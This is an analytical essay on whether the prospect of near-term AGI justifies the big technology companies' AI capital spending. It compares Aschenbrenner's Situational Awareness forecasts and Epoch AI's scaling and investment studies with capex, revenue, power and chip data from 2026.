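# Aschenbrenner and Epoch AI on whether near-term AGI justifies AI capital spending

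## How much is being spent on AI and what it must earn

Since 2023 a few American technology companies have multiplied their spending on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). This is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power supply. Most of it comes from five hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud data centres at the largest scale: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. They are spending far more than customers currently pay for AI, and whether that is sensible depends a good deal on what one expects AI to become.

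One defence of the spending is that the data centres are a bargain if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is only a few years off. AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of a skilled human. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that case in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which forecast AGI and a trillion-dollar computing cluster within the decade. He then started an investment fund of the same name. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI's computing power, costs and capabilities, studied how far developers could scale up training by 2030. Its economic model, GATE, estimates how much investment would be worth making if AI comes to automate human work.

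### The spending

The five companies' capex was $155 billion in 2022, hardly changed in 2023, and then rose sharply. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, compiled the figures from company filings and earnings calls: $381 billion in 2025, a forecast of $755 billion for 2026, and about $1,090 billion for 2027. The 2027 figure is their own estimate, since no company had issued formal guidance that far ahead. The table compares their figures with the companies' guidance as of autumn 2026, in billions of dollars.

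| | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2026 latest guidance | 2027 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | 90–95 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | 810–835 | 1,090 |
| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% | about 2.6% | 3.4% |

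For comparison, investment in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of GDP. The shares are approximate because they compare the companies' worldwide capex with US GDP.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the guidance for the first four companies and counts more than $210 billion of spending in the third quarter alone, up 84% on a year earlier. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Amazon told investors to expect "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet said its capex would "increase significantly". Oracle's figure covers its fiscal year to May 2027, according to *Oracle Q1 Results* (Holloway, 2026), so the combined total mixes reporting periods. The company expects its own net cash outlay to be no more than $70 billion of Oracle's figure, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese-language account of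 its September earnings call.

The companies used to pay for AI comfortably out of their other businesses, but that is changing. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

Not all of the money goes to AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion third-quarter capex, or 65%. Amazon also builds warehouses, and AWS runs plenty of ordinary software. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, cites an estimate from the credit-research firm CreditSights that roughly 75% of the top five's 2026 capex is for AI. The research firm Exponential View got a lower share by extending the pre-boom trend and counting only the spending above it. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, a summary of that work,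 gives $535 billion out of $848 billion for 2026, or 63%. The $848 billion includes "neoclouds", smaller companies that mostly rent out AI chips.

### What the equipment must earn

Setting one year's capex against one year's sales is a poor test, because the equipment goes on working for several years. Economists ask instead what an asset must earn each year to cover its loss of value and the return its owners require. They call this the user cost of capital:

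user cost = (required return + depreciation rate) × value of the capital

Suppose a company buys a rack of chips for $100,000. Over the year the rack loses a quarter of its value, or $25,000. The company's owners could have earned 15%, or $15,000, on another investment of similar risk. To match that return, the rack has to bring in $40,000 that year after the company has paid for electricity and staff.

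The same calculation applies to the whole buildout. Wachter and Wachter assume 25% annual depreciation, which corresponds to a four-year life for servers and chips, and a 15% required return, the baseline in a Vanguard study that considers 10% to 25%. The five companies' capex from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2.45 trillion, but some of that equipment will have worn out by the end of the period. In Wachter and Wachter's model of investment under uncertainty, about $1.67 trillion of capital remains. Depreciation and the required return together come to 40% of that, so the companies must earn about $667 billion a year in gross profit, meaning revenue minus running costs but before depreciation. Roughly $417 billion of that covers depreciation, and $250 billion is the return to the owners.

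The $1.67 trillion figure comes from a model in which the companies buy most of their equipment at the start of the period, whereas actual spending is concentrated towards 2027. Applying 25% depreciation to each year's actual and projected capex gives a larger capital stock, about $2.16 trillion, but that includes warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. If $155 billion a year, the 2022 level, would have been spent without AI, the AI part falls to about $1.54 trillion, which would have to earn about $617 billion. The two corrections nearly cancel, so $667 billion is a reasonable working figure for required earnings.

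Gentler assumptions lower the figure, but it is still large. The last column of the table below shows how much value AI would have to create if its sellers kept a third of that value.

| Required return | Depreciation | Surviving capital | Needed each year | Value AI must create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 25% | $1.67 trillion | $667 billion | $2.0 trillion |
| 10% | 25% | $1.67 trillion | $584 billion | $1.8 trillion |
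| 8% | 15% | $2.05 trillion | $470 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| none | 25% | $1.67 trillion | $417 billion | $1.3 trillion |

Slower depreciation helps less than one might expect, because more equipment survives and all of it has to earn a return. (The $2.05 trillion comes from rerunning Wachter and Wachter's formula at 15% with the same starting stock.)

Decent evidence supports slower depreciation. Alphabet's accounts spread the cost of servers over six years. Oracle's management said that it had renewed the contract or found a new customer for every graphics chip whose rental ended in the quarter to August, at a 20% higher price, and most of those chips were at least four years old. But Oracle got those prices during a shortage. According to Business Engineer, a one-year rental of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, cost $3.05 an hour at launch, fell to $1.70 in mid-2025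 when buyers feared a glut, and had recovered to $2.40 by mid-2026. Old chips hold their value as long as demand exceeds supply, and whether it will continue to do so is in dispute.

### How much of the value sellers can keep

A customer who saves $100 by using AI will pay less than $100 for it. The capture share is the part of the value AI creates that its sellers keep as revenue. If it is one-third, AI must create about $2 trillion a year of value for the economy for its sellers to receive $667 billion. This estimate is slightly low because it treats the $667 billion as revenue, and sellers must also pay for power and salaries.

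The $2 trillion in labour savings would have to come from a wide range of jobs. The pay and benefits of every software developer in the United States total perhaps $450 billion a year, so replacing all of them and keeping a third of the savings would bring in only $150 billion. If the work that AI could do cognitively, and that involves little physical labour, pays $8.5 trillion a year (around 59% of the US wage bill), AI would have to raise productivity across all of it by about 24% to save $2 trillion. Under the 8% return and 15% depreciation in the table, the required gain is still about 17%.

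One-third is probably optimistic. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, because competitors copied them and prices fell. At that rate AI would have to create around $30 trillion a year to pay for the equipment, nearly the whole of US GDP, but this figure is too high because Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return, while the $667 billion includes the normal return. Older case studies suggest that innovators keep a larger share. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues looked at 17 industrial innovations in 1977 and found a median return of 25% to the innovator and 56% to society. A third therefore looks attainable for a successful product that rivals can't easily copy.

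AI models are not obviously that kind of product. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and the best of these trail the leading closed models by months. Performance that cost $30 per million tokens in 2023 cost about $0.10 by mid-2026 (AI companies bill by the token, a fragment of text). On OpenRouter, a service that lets customers pick a model for each request, the combined token share of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic fell from 72% to 33% in a year. OpenRouter's users shop around more than most, so the market as a whole has not moved that far, but the drop suggests that leading companies can lose share quickly when switching is easy.

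Cheap models hurt hyperscalers less than AI labs, because even an open-weight model needs chips, which hyperscalers can rent out. Lower prices also increase use. Exponential View estimates that a 10% price cut yields 12% to 18% more tokens, enough to raise total spending slightly, but serving those tokens takes more computing unless efficiency also improves. The hyperscalers' biggest tenants are also the labs with the most to lose from a price war. Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

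### What AI earns now

Totals for AI revenue can count the same money more than once. When a customer pays $100 for Cursor, an AI coding tool, Cursor pays about $60 of that to a lab such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which pays about $30 of it to a cloud company. The three companies' sales add up to about $190 from $100 of customer spending. Exponential View removed the double counting and found $110 billion of generative-AI revenue over the twelve months to mid-2026. By then, revenue was running at about $175 billion a year.

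That second figure is a run rate, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Run rates make a fast-growing company's revenue look higher than what it has booked. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion at the end of October 2026. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the calculation as 28 days of usage fees multiplied by 13, plus a month of subscriptions multiplied by 12. Anthropic booked $16.96 billion in revenue in the third quarter, or about $68 billion annualised. OpenAI told investors that its revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November.

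Together the two labs bring in about $131 billion a year at their current rate. The $175 billion already includes them at their smaller mid-year size, so the two figures shouldn't be added. Allowing for the labs' growth since then, a fair guess for the industry total in late 2026 is somewhere above $200 billion. Some of that is the hyperscalers' own money returning to them, since Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing power. The total also leaves out money that AI earns indirectly, for instance by improving Meta's advertising.

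AI revenue is perhaps a third of the required $667 billion, and only part of that revenue is gross profit. But the equipment doesn't need to earn $667 billion until the 2027 purchases are in place, and Exponential View found that revenue from AI applications and models was growing almost threefold a year. If the whole industry kept up that pace from mid-2026, sales would pass $667 billion in the second half of 2027, even without AGI. Exponential View estimates that AI revenue already exceeds the depreciation on AI equipment, but this is a lower bar, because depreciation spreads the cost of chips over six years and doesn't include a return to the owners.

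Growth may not continue at this pace. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) describes two months without growth and a quarter nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic warns that its run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

Some economists doubt that AI will create that much value. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by about 0.7% over ten years. The $2 trillion of value that the hyperscalers need within a few years is about 6.4% of US GDP, nine times as much. Their customers are all over the world, but even as a share of the world economy, which is roughly four times the size of America's, the $2 trillion is more than double Acemoglu's figure. His estimate looks low now, because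 he worked from studies of what 2023's models could do and today's can do far more, but it would have to be far too low for the spending to pay off.

Revenue from AGI is meant to fill this gap. If AI could do most of the work behind that $8.5 trillion of wages, its sellers could collect $667 billion by charging eight cents per dollar of wages, and they might still collect that much under fierce competition. But this would have to happen soon, because at 25% annual depreciation, chips bought in 2026 will have lost about two-thirds of their value by 2030.

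## Aschenbrenner's argument for the trillion-dollar cluster

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) starts with the growth in computing and discusses customers later. He writes that the computing used to train the largest AI models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so half an OOM a year is growth of about 3.2 times a year, or tenfold every two years. In the chapter on investment, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he extends the trend to 2030 and works out the cost and power draw of the largest training cluster, a group of chips wired together to work on one job.

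### From the computing trend to a trillion dollars

Aschenbrenner's baseline is GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022. Outside analysts estimated that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same computing power). Aschenbrenner calculates the cost of that cluster in two ways and gets about $500 million each time. The first is to rent 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour each for two to three years. The second is to buy 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each and double the total, because chips make up about half the cost of a cluster. The $100 million often quoted for GPT-4 covers only a few months' rent, and nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just three months.

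| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | the Hoover Dam |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | a small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | over 20% of US electricity |

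The power column assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout, but the cost column is less consistent. Ten thousand GPT-4 clusters would cost $5 trillion at 2022 prices, and Aschenbrenner gets to $1 trillion by assuming that computing per dollar improves by about 35% a year. Over eight years, that rate would actually bring the cost down to about $450 billion, and an improvement of 22% a year would be enough to reach $1 trillion. He calls the figures back-of-the-envelope and expects the need for new power plants to push costs up, so an error of a factor of two would probably not bother him. It might matter to investors, because at the 40% user cost worked out earlier, a trillion-dollar cluster has to earn $400 billion a year in gross profit, while a $450 billion one has to earn $180 billion.

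The largest cluster would account for only part of the industry's spending, because companies also need chips to run finished models for customers, and several companies will build large clusters at once. Aschenbrenner therefore forecasts worldwide AI investment separately. He estimates that it was about $150 billion in 2024, mainly because Nvidia's data-centre sales were approaching $100 billion a year and close to half of data-centre spending goes on things other than chips. He projects that the total will roughly double every year. The last column compares AI's chip needs with the 2024 capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

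| Year | World AI investment | AI chips shipped, in H100-equivalents | Power, as share of US electricity | Share of TSMC's advanced capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

Eight trillion dollars is about a quarter of US GDP. Most of the chapter defends a much smaller figure, the $1 trillion a year that Aschenbrenner expected by 2027. In support, he could cite the chipmaker AMD's forecast of a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027, which implies more than $700 billion of total investment. AMD has since forecast a $1 trillion market for 2030, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026). At the same ratio, that implies less than $2 trillion of investment, under a quarter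 of Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion. He supports spending on the 2030 scale only in a footnote, where he argues that $10 trillion a year would become plausible if AGI sped up economic growth, since fast-growing countries invest a large part of their income.

### Where the revenue would come from

Press reports put OpenAI's revenue run rate at $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024, a doubling in six months. Aschenbrenner extrapolated this growth to $10 billion by early 2025 and then, "very naively", to $100 billion by mid-2026. The $100 billion figure was for a large technology company such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, and included only revenue from AI products and from selling access to models.

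Aschenbrenner's extrapolation reaches $100 billion a few months too early because he rounded up along the way. Doubling every six months from $2 billion in February 2024 gives December 2026. Starting instead from an estimate he cites of $5 billion in AI revenue at Microsoft gives around August 2026.

Aschenbrenner used Microsoft Office to make $100 billion seem less outlandish. Office had about 350 million paid subscribers. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would collect $140 billion a year, and the average office worker would have to save only a few hours a month to justify the price.

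Microsoft sells such an add-on, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had passed 30 million paid seats by July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) estimates that Microsoft 365 has 464 million paid seats, so about 6.5% of them include Copilot. At its launch price of $30 a month, 30 million seats bring in about $11 billion a year. Microsoft also charges for heavy use, and Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers paying that way grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September. Still, Microsoft has sold about a quarter of the seats in Aschenbrenner's example, at under a third of the price.

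In a footnote, Aschenbrenner allows that models short of AGI may earn money slowly because companies have to rebuild their workflows around them. A model that could join a company like a new remote employee would require far less of this rebuilding, so revenue might stay low for a while and then jump.

### A staged bet and a bet on wages

Two arguments for the spending run together in the chapter, and they need different things to be true.

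One argument is that companies can build up to the trillion-dollar cluster in stages, as long as each tenfold increase in investment earns enough to justify the next. The GPT-4 cluster cost $500 million, and Microsoft and OpenAI were soon taking in billions a year. A 2024 cluster costing billions would pay off if their revenue reached $10 billion. Investors don't have to believe in AGI to invest on this basis, and those who doubt the next step can wait for the results of the last one.

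Aschenbrenner's other argument is about wages. He writes that "Beyond $100B, it gets harder to see the contours", and beyond that point his argument relies on AGI. White-collar workers worldwide earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so he argues that AI that automated even a fraction of their work would pay for the trillion-dollar cluster. Revenue earned before AGI can't confirm this, because it comes from products that help workers rather than replace them.

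The staged bet depends on revenue growing faster than costs. In Aschenbrenner's table, the cost of the largest cluster rises about 2.6-fold a year, while revenue that doubles every six months rises fourfold. That comfortable margin has shrunk. Industry-wide sales of AI applications and models have been growing almost threefold a year, slightly faster than the cluster's cost, but Microsoft's AI revenue has been growing more slowly than that cost, at about 2.2-fold.

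He also makes the test too easy by comparing a company's whole AI revenue with the price of one cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, one of the largest in operation, cost $35 billion, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). At a 40% user cost, the site must earn $14 billion a year, well below Anthropic's $81 billion run rate. But Anthropic uses many other sites. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes, or about $108 billion a year. That is more than all of its current revenue, and it excludes payroll.

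Those commitments also show how hard it is to invest in stages. Aschenbrenner himself points out that companies plan clusters years before they open, so although they can slow down, they have to order the next one before the last has had time to earn much.

Amazon's shares fell 7% in late trading after its October results, even though sales at its cloud division had grown 39.3%, the fastest in nearly five years. Alphabet's fell sharply after it spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in a quarter. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, attributes much of investors' worry to the cash the companies are burning. Strong cloud growth may not show that the spending is justified, because much of that growth can come from a few AI labs that are themselves spending investors' money. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed relying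 on "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you", though he has an interest in saying so.

The wage argument works well for one trillion-dollar cluster. Suppose white-collar wages come to $30 trillion a year and AI sellers keep a third of the value they create. To earn $400 billion, they would have to create $1.2 trillion of value, equal to 4% of those wages. (This again treats revenue as gross profit.)

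The argument is much weaker for the $8 trillion of annual investment. If investment doubled every year up to that level and the equipment lost a quarter of its value annually, companies would own about $12.8 trillion of equipment in 2030. They would need to earn $5.1 trillion a year from it, which would require AI to create over $15 trillion of value, or half of all white-collar wages. AI would have to do that much work almost as soon as the equipment was running. Competition would make this even harder, because firms won't pay a third of a worker's salary for AI if they can get it for a tenth.

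Aschenbrenner thought that if commercial returns fell short, the United States government might fund the project itself for national security reasons. Dubach found that, as of May 2026, Congress had appropriated nothing on that scale.

### What the largest cluster would be for

Aschenbrenner writes in a parenthesis after the cluster table that AGI will probably need only "a ~$100B cluster, or less". If he is right, the prospect of AGI justifies a cluster between the sizes listed for 2026 and 2028, and the trillion-dollar cluster needs a separate reason.

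Aschenbrenner suggests that developers might use the trillion-dollar cluster to train and run superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, or might need it if AGI proves harder than expected. The second possibility is a reason to be able to build more, but it also weakens the wage argument, because investors would be spending ten times as much on something that had just failed to arrive when expected. Superintelligence might be worth almost any price, but Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate its revenue.

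He also expects that having the most computing power will still matter after AGI. This is more plausible, because if a chip can do a skilled worker's job, companies will want as many chips as they can get. But the chips don't all need to be in one place. Copies of a finished model can run in hundreds of ordinary data centres close to cheap power, so this is a reason to buy trillions of dollars of chips rather than to build a single 100 GW cluster.

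If $100 billion is enough to build AGI, several companies can afford it. They would then compete on price, so more of the value would go to customers and less to the companies that built it.

### Railways, telecoms and Apollo

Aschenbrenner answers the objection that nobody has ever spent this much with a list of cases in which people did.

- The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of US GDP in their peak years, or about $100 billion a year today. AI investment of $1 trillion a year would be about 3%.
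- Telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion, in today's money, in internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001.
- British railway investment between 1841 and 1850 added up to about 40% of a year's GDP. The same share of US GDP would be about $11 trillion over a decade.
- China has invested more than 40% of its GDP every year for two decades.
- Britain borrowed more than 100% of its GDP in each world war.

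These cases show that an economy can fund investment on this scale, but the two closest parallels are discouraging for investors. Railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s, and many telecoms companies went bankrupt after 2001. The tracks and cables remained useful to the public for decades, whereas AI chips lose most of their value in a few years, so a later owner would get much less. The wartime and space programmes didn't have to make a profit, and China's figure covers its whole economy, including housing and roads.

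Aschenbrenner's full forecast also exceeds the railway precedent. Estimating the years missing from his investment table gives a total of about $16 trillion from 2024 to 2030, compared with the railway equivalent of $11 trillion over a longer period.

### Gas, turbines and chips

Aschenbrenner thought companies would have more trouble finding 10 GW of power than the money. US electricity generation had grown barely 5% in a decade. He proposed using natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania alone produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough for nearly 150 GW from simple generators or 250 GW from combined-cycle plants, which also use the waste heat.

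Aschenbrenner estimates that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new gas wells. One rig drills roughly three wells a month, so 40 extra rigs could finish in ten months, and the Marcellus had about 80 rigs as recently as 2019. His well count is slightly low, because at the output he gives for a new well, 1,200 wells would fuel about 83 GW of combined-cycle plants. A few more months of drilling would cover the difference.

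The power plants are the harder part. Aschenbrenner budgeted $100 billion for 100 GW of capacity and thought companies could build combined-cycle plants in about two years. He wrote that the barriers were "entirely self-made": climate commitments, permits and utility regulation.

Developers have turned to gas much as he expected. Dubach reports that Meta ordered ten gas plants for its Hyperion site in Louisiana and that the US had more than 250 GW of new gas capacity in the pipeline. But waiting times for the largest turbines have reached six years, so one ordered now might not arrive until late 2032. Permit reform would not quickly shorten the wait, because the factories can't make turbines fast enough.

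Aschenbrenner was less worried about chips, since AI used under 10% of TSMC's advanced capacity. If TSMC used all of it for AI, one year's production would be enough for the trillion-dollar cluster. But phones and laptops need chips too, and many AI companies want their own clusters, so TSMC would have to build dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each. With memory and packaging (the step that joins processors to memory), the total cost could exceed $1 trillion. He thought TSMC might choose not to expand that fast.

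### The forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner stands to gain through his fund if investors adopt his view. He ends the chapter with a hint about Nvidia and TSMC shares, adding that AI was "not even close to fully priced in". Dubach points out that financial analysts, unlike essayists, normally have to disclose such interests. But Aschenbrenner's forecasts have dates and numbers, so readers can check them.

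| Forecast | Late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion of AI investment in 2026 | $535–625 billion | Met or exceeded |
| Largest cluster of 1 million H100-equivalents | About 1.1 million at the largest site | Met for the site, unknown for a training run |
| Largest cluster draws 1 GW | 1.04 GW | Met for the site |
| AI uses 5% of US electricity | 2.5–3.4%, from an incomplete count | Probably behind |
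| $100 billion AI run rate at one large company by mid-2026 | $37 billion at Microsoft in April | Missed |
| AI does an AI researcher's work by 2027 | | A year left |

Both investment figures count only spending on AI. The lower one is Exponential View's, and the higher one applies CreditSights' estimate that AI accounts for 75% of spending to the top five companies' latest guidance. Neither covers the whole world, so Aschenbrenner's forecast was, if anything, too low. His figure of $1 trillion for 2027 is less certain. The five companies are estimated to spend $1,090 billion that year, of which $690–820 billion would go to AI. Other companies and countries would have to supply the rest of the $1 trillion.

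**The largest cluster.** Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment. Colossus 2, which SpaceXAI runs in Tennessee, has less power (946 MW) but more computing capacity, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This is 3.3-fold growth a year, almost exactly Aschenbrenner's half an order of magnitude. However, his table covers training clusters, and a company may divide one site among many jobs, so outsiders can't tell whether a training run has used a million H100-equivalents.

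Aschenbrenner's figures for 2028 look harder to reach. Among sites already under construction, Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the most computing power in January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, while his trend would give about 5 million. The gap in electrical power is much wider. The largest planned site will have about 2.3 GW in 2028, against his 10 GW, partly because newer chips need far less than a kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Needing less power for the same computing helps his case, and Epoch AI's projections for 2030 also assume less power than his.

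Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined power capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling. The centres typically use 60–80% of that capacity, or 12–16 GW, which is 2.5–3.4% of average US electricity generation. The count leaves out smaller sites, which could account for some of the gap to 5%.

Microsoft's AI business reached a run rate of $37 billion in April 2026, up 123% in a year, The American Bazaar reported. If that growth continued, it would pass $100 billion around the middle of 2027, about a year later than Aschenbrenner predicted. Amazon's cloud division has a run rate of $184 billion, according to Amazon (2026), and Microsoft's Azure took in $33.2 billion in the September quarter, according to Bishop (2026), but both figures include all kinds of cloud computing, not just AI.

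Anthropic has come closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than any of the companies he named. Doubling OpenAI's February 2024 run rate of $2 billion every six months gives $81 billion at the end of October 2026, which is exactly Anthropic's run rate. But this comparison makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because it replaces OpenAI with the fastest-growing lab after the fact. OpenAI's run rate is about $50 billion and has recently stalled. Still, he was right that some AI company could grow this fast without AGI, which most people in 2024 would have doubted.

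**AGI.** Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. His forecast runs through the end of that year, so it can't be judged yet. It is also narrower than AGI as defined here, and much narrower than the wage argument requires, because AI researchers earn a tiny share of the world's white-collar wages. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to extend AI to other office work quickly by improving AI themselves, perhaps making ten years of algorithmic progress in one. If that took several years instead, chips bought in 2027 would wear out before AI could do most office work, even if his 2027 forecast was right.

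## Epoch AI on what can be built and what it would be worth

Aschenbrenner extended a trend in computing to a trillion-dollar cluster and then looked for the revenue to pay for it. Epoch AI began with the narrower question of whether companies could physically keep scaling up.

### The largest training run possible by 2030

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Epoch AI measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs. OpenAI probably used about 2e25 FLOP (a 2 followed by 25 zeros) to train GPT-4. The computing used in the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years of that growth would lead to runs of 2e29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's total and about as large an increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

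Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Available to one training run by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion–20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | | 3e30–1e32 |

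Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP was feasible and that power would probably run short first. American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, and 15% annual growth would bring that to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, it could use about 8 GW. The 30 GW estimate now looks low, because the AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks had reached 20.4 GW by late 2026, though some of them may be outside the United States.

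Chip output depended mainly on packaging and on making the fast memory that sits beside the processor, both of which were hard to expand. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, enough in its median case for a training run of 9e29 FLOP.

Data is the most uncertain constraint. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, about 30 times as much as the largest known training set. Developers usually increase a model's size in proportion to its data, so 30 times the data supports about 900 times the computing, or 8e28 FLOP. That is less than half of 2e29 FLOP, and developers would have to make up the difference with images, video or AI-generated text.

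Latency limits the size of a training run because a model has to finish one batch of data before it starts the next, and larger models take longer on each batch. A large enough run would take too long however many chips the developer had, but it would have to be at least 15 times larger than the run Epoch AI expected.

### Six gigawatts or a hundred

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, so the cluster needed 27 MW. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Against that, Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long:

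27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster is for a scale-up of the same size, but he assumed 100 million H100-equivalents at a kilowatt each. Epoch AI arrived at 6 GW, about one-seventeenth of his total, with fewer chips and less power per chip. It needed about 20 million H100-equivalents, because longer training runs and 8-bit arithmetic let each chip do more computation, and 6 GW works out to about 300 watts for each.

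Chip efficiency has so far improved about as fast as expected. On Epoch AI's trend, power use per H100-equivalent should have fallen from 1,700 watts in 2024 to about 1,040 by 2026. Colossus 2 uses about 860 watts per H100-equivalent, or roughly 1,030 with a fifth added for cooling.

### Sixty trillion dollars of wages

A cluster for a 2e29 FLOP training run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. To explain why anyone might pay that, Epoch AI pointed out that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. If AI could effectively substitute for human labour, it would make sense to invest trillions to capture even a fraction of that sum.

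If AI could already replace workers, $3 trillion of equipment could pay for itself. At the 40% user cost used earlier, the equipment would have to earn $1.2 trillion a year. If sellers keep a third of the value they create, AI must create $3.6 trillion a year, or 6% of the $60 trillion the world pays for labour. But Epoch AI gave no date or probability for AI that can replace workers. The $60 trillion also includes the pay of cooks, builders and nurses, whose work would require robots as well as chips. Epoch AI called the question of whether companies or governments would invest "ultimately outside the scope of this article".

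It did suggest that a model such as GPT-5 bringing in more than $20 billion in its first year would be an early sign that returns might be large enough. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 but doesn't publish revenue by model, so outsiders can't check this directly. The company as a whole took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so its revenue over GPT-5's first year was probably around $20 billion or somewhat more, but newer models earned part of that. Even if GPT-5 had clearly passed $20 billion, that would justify only the next step in spending, since $20 billion a year can support at most $50 billion of equipment at a 40% user cost.

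### Matching revenue to clusters

Google DeepMind, whose parent company is one of the biggest spenders on AI, commissioned Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025). Epoch AI again extended existing trends, this time including revenue, and projected that the largest training cluster of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, a fifth of Aschenbrenner's figure. The leading labs' revenue had been growing about threefold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that continued. Cluster costs had been rising only 1.9-fold a year, so developers could, as in Aschenbrenner's account, see evidence of returns at each stage before paying for the next.

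A $200 billion cluster has to earn $80 billion a year, about as much as Anthropic's run rate in October 2026. But a lab also needs chips to serve its customers. Epoch AI found that developers had been using 60–80% of their computing for inference (running finished models). If that split holds, a lab with a $200 billion training cluster would need $500 billion to $1 trillion of equipment in total, and $200–400 billion a year of gross profit to pay for it. One more tripling would bring Anthropic's revenue to about $243 billion by late 2027, so the projection is plausible but leaves little room for a shortfall.

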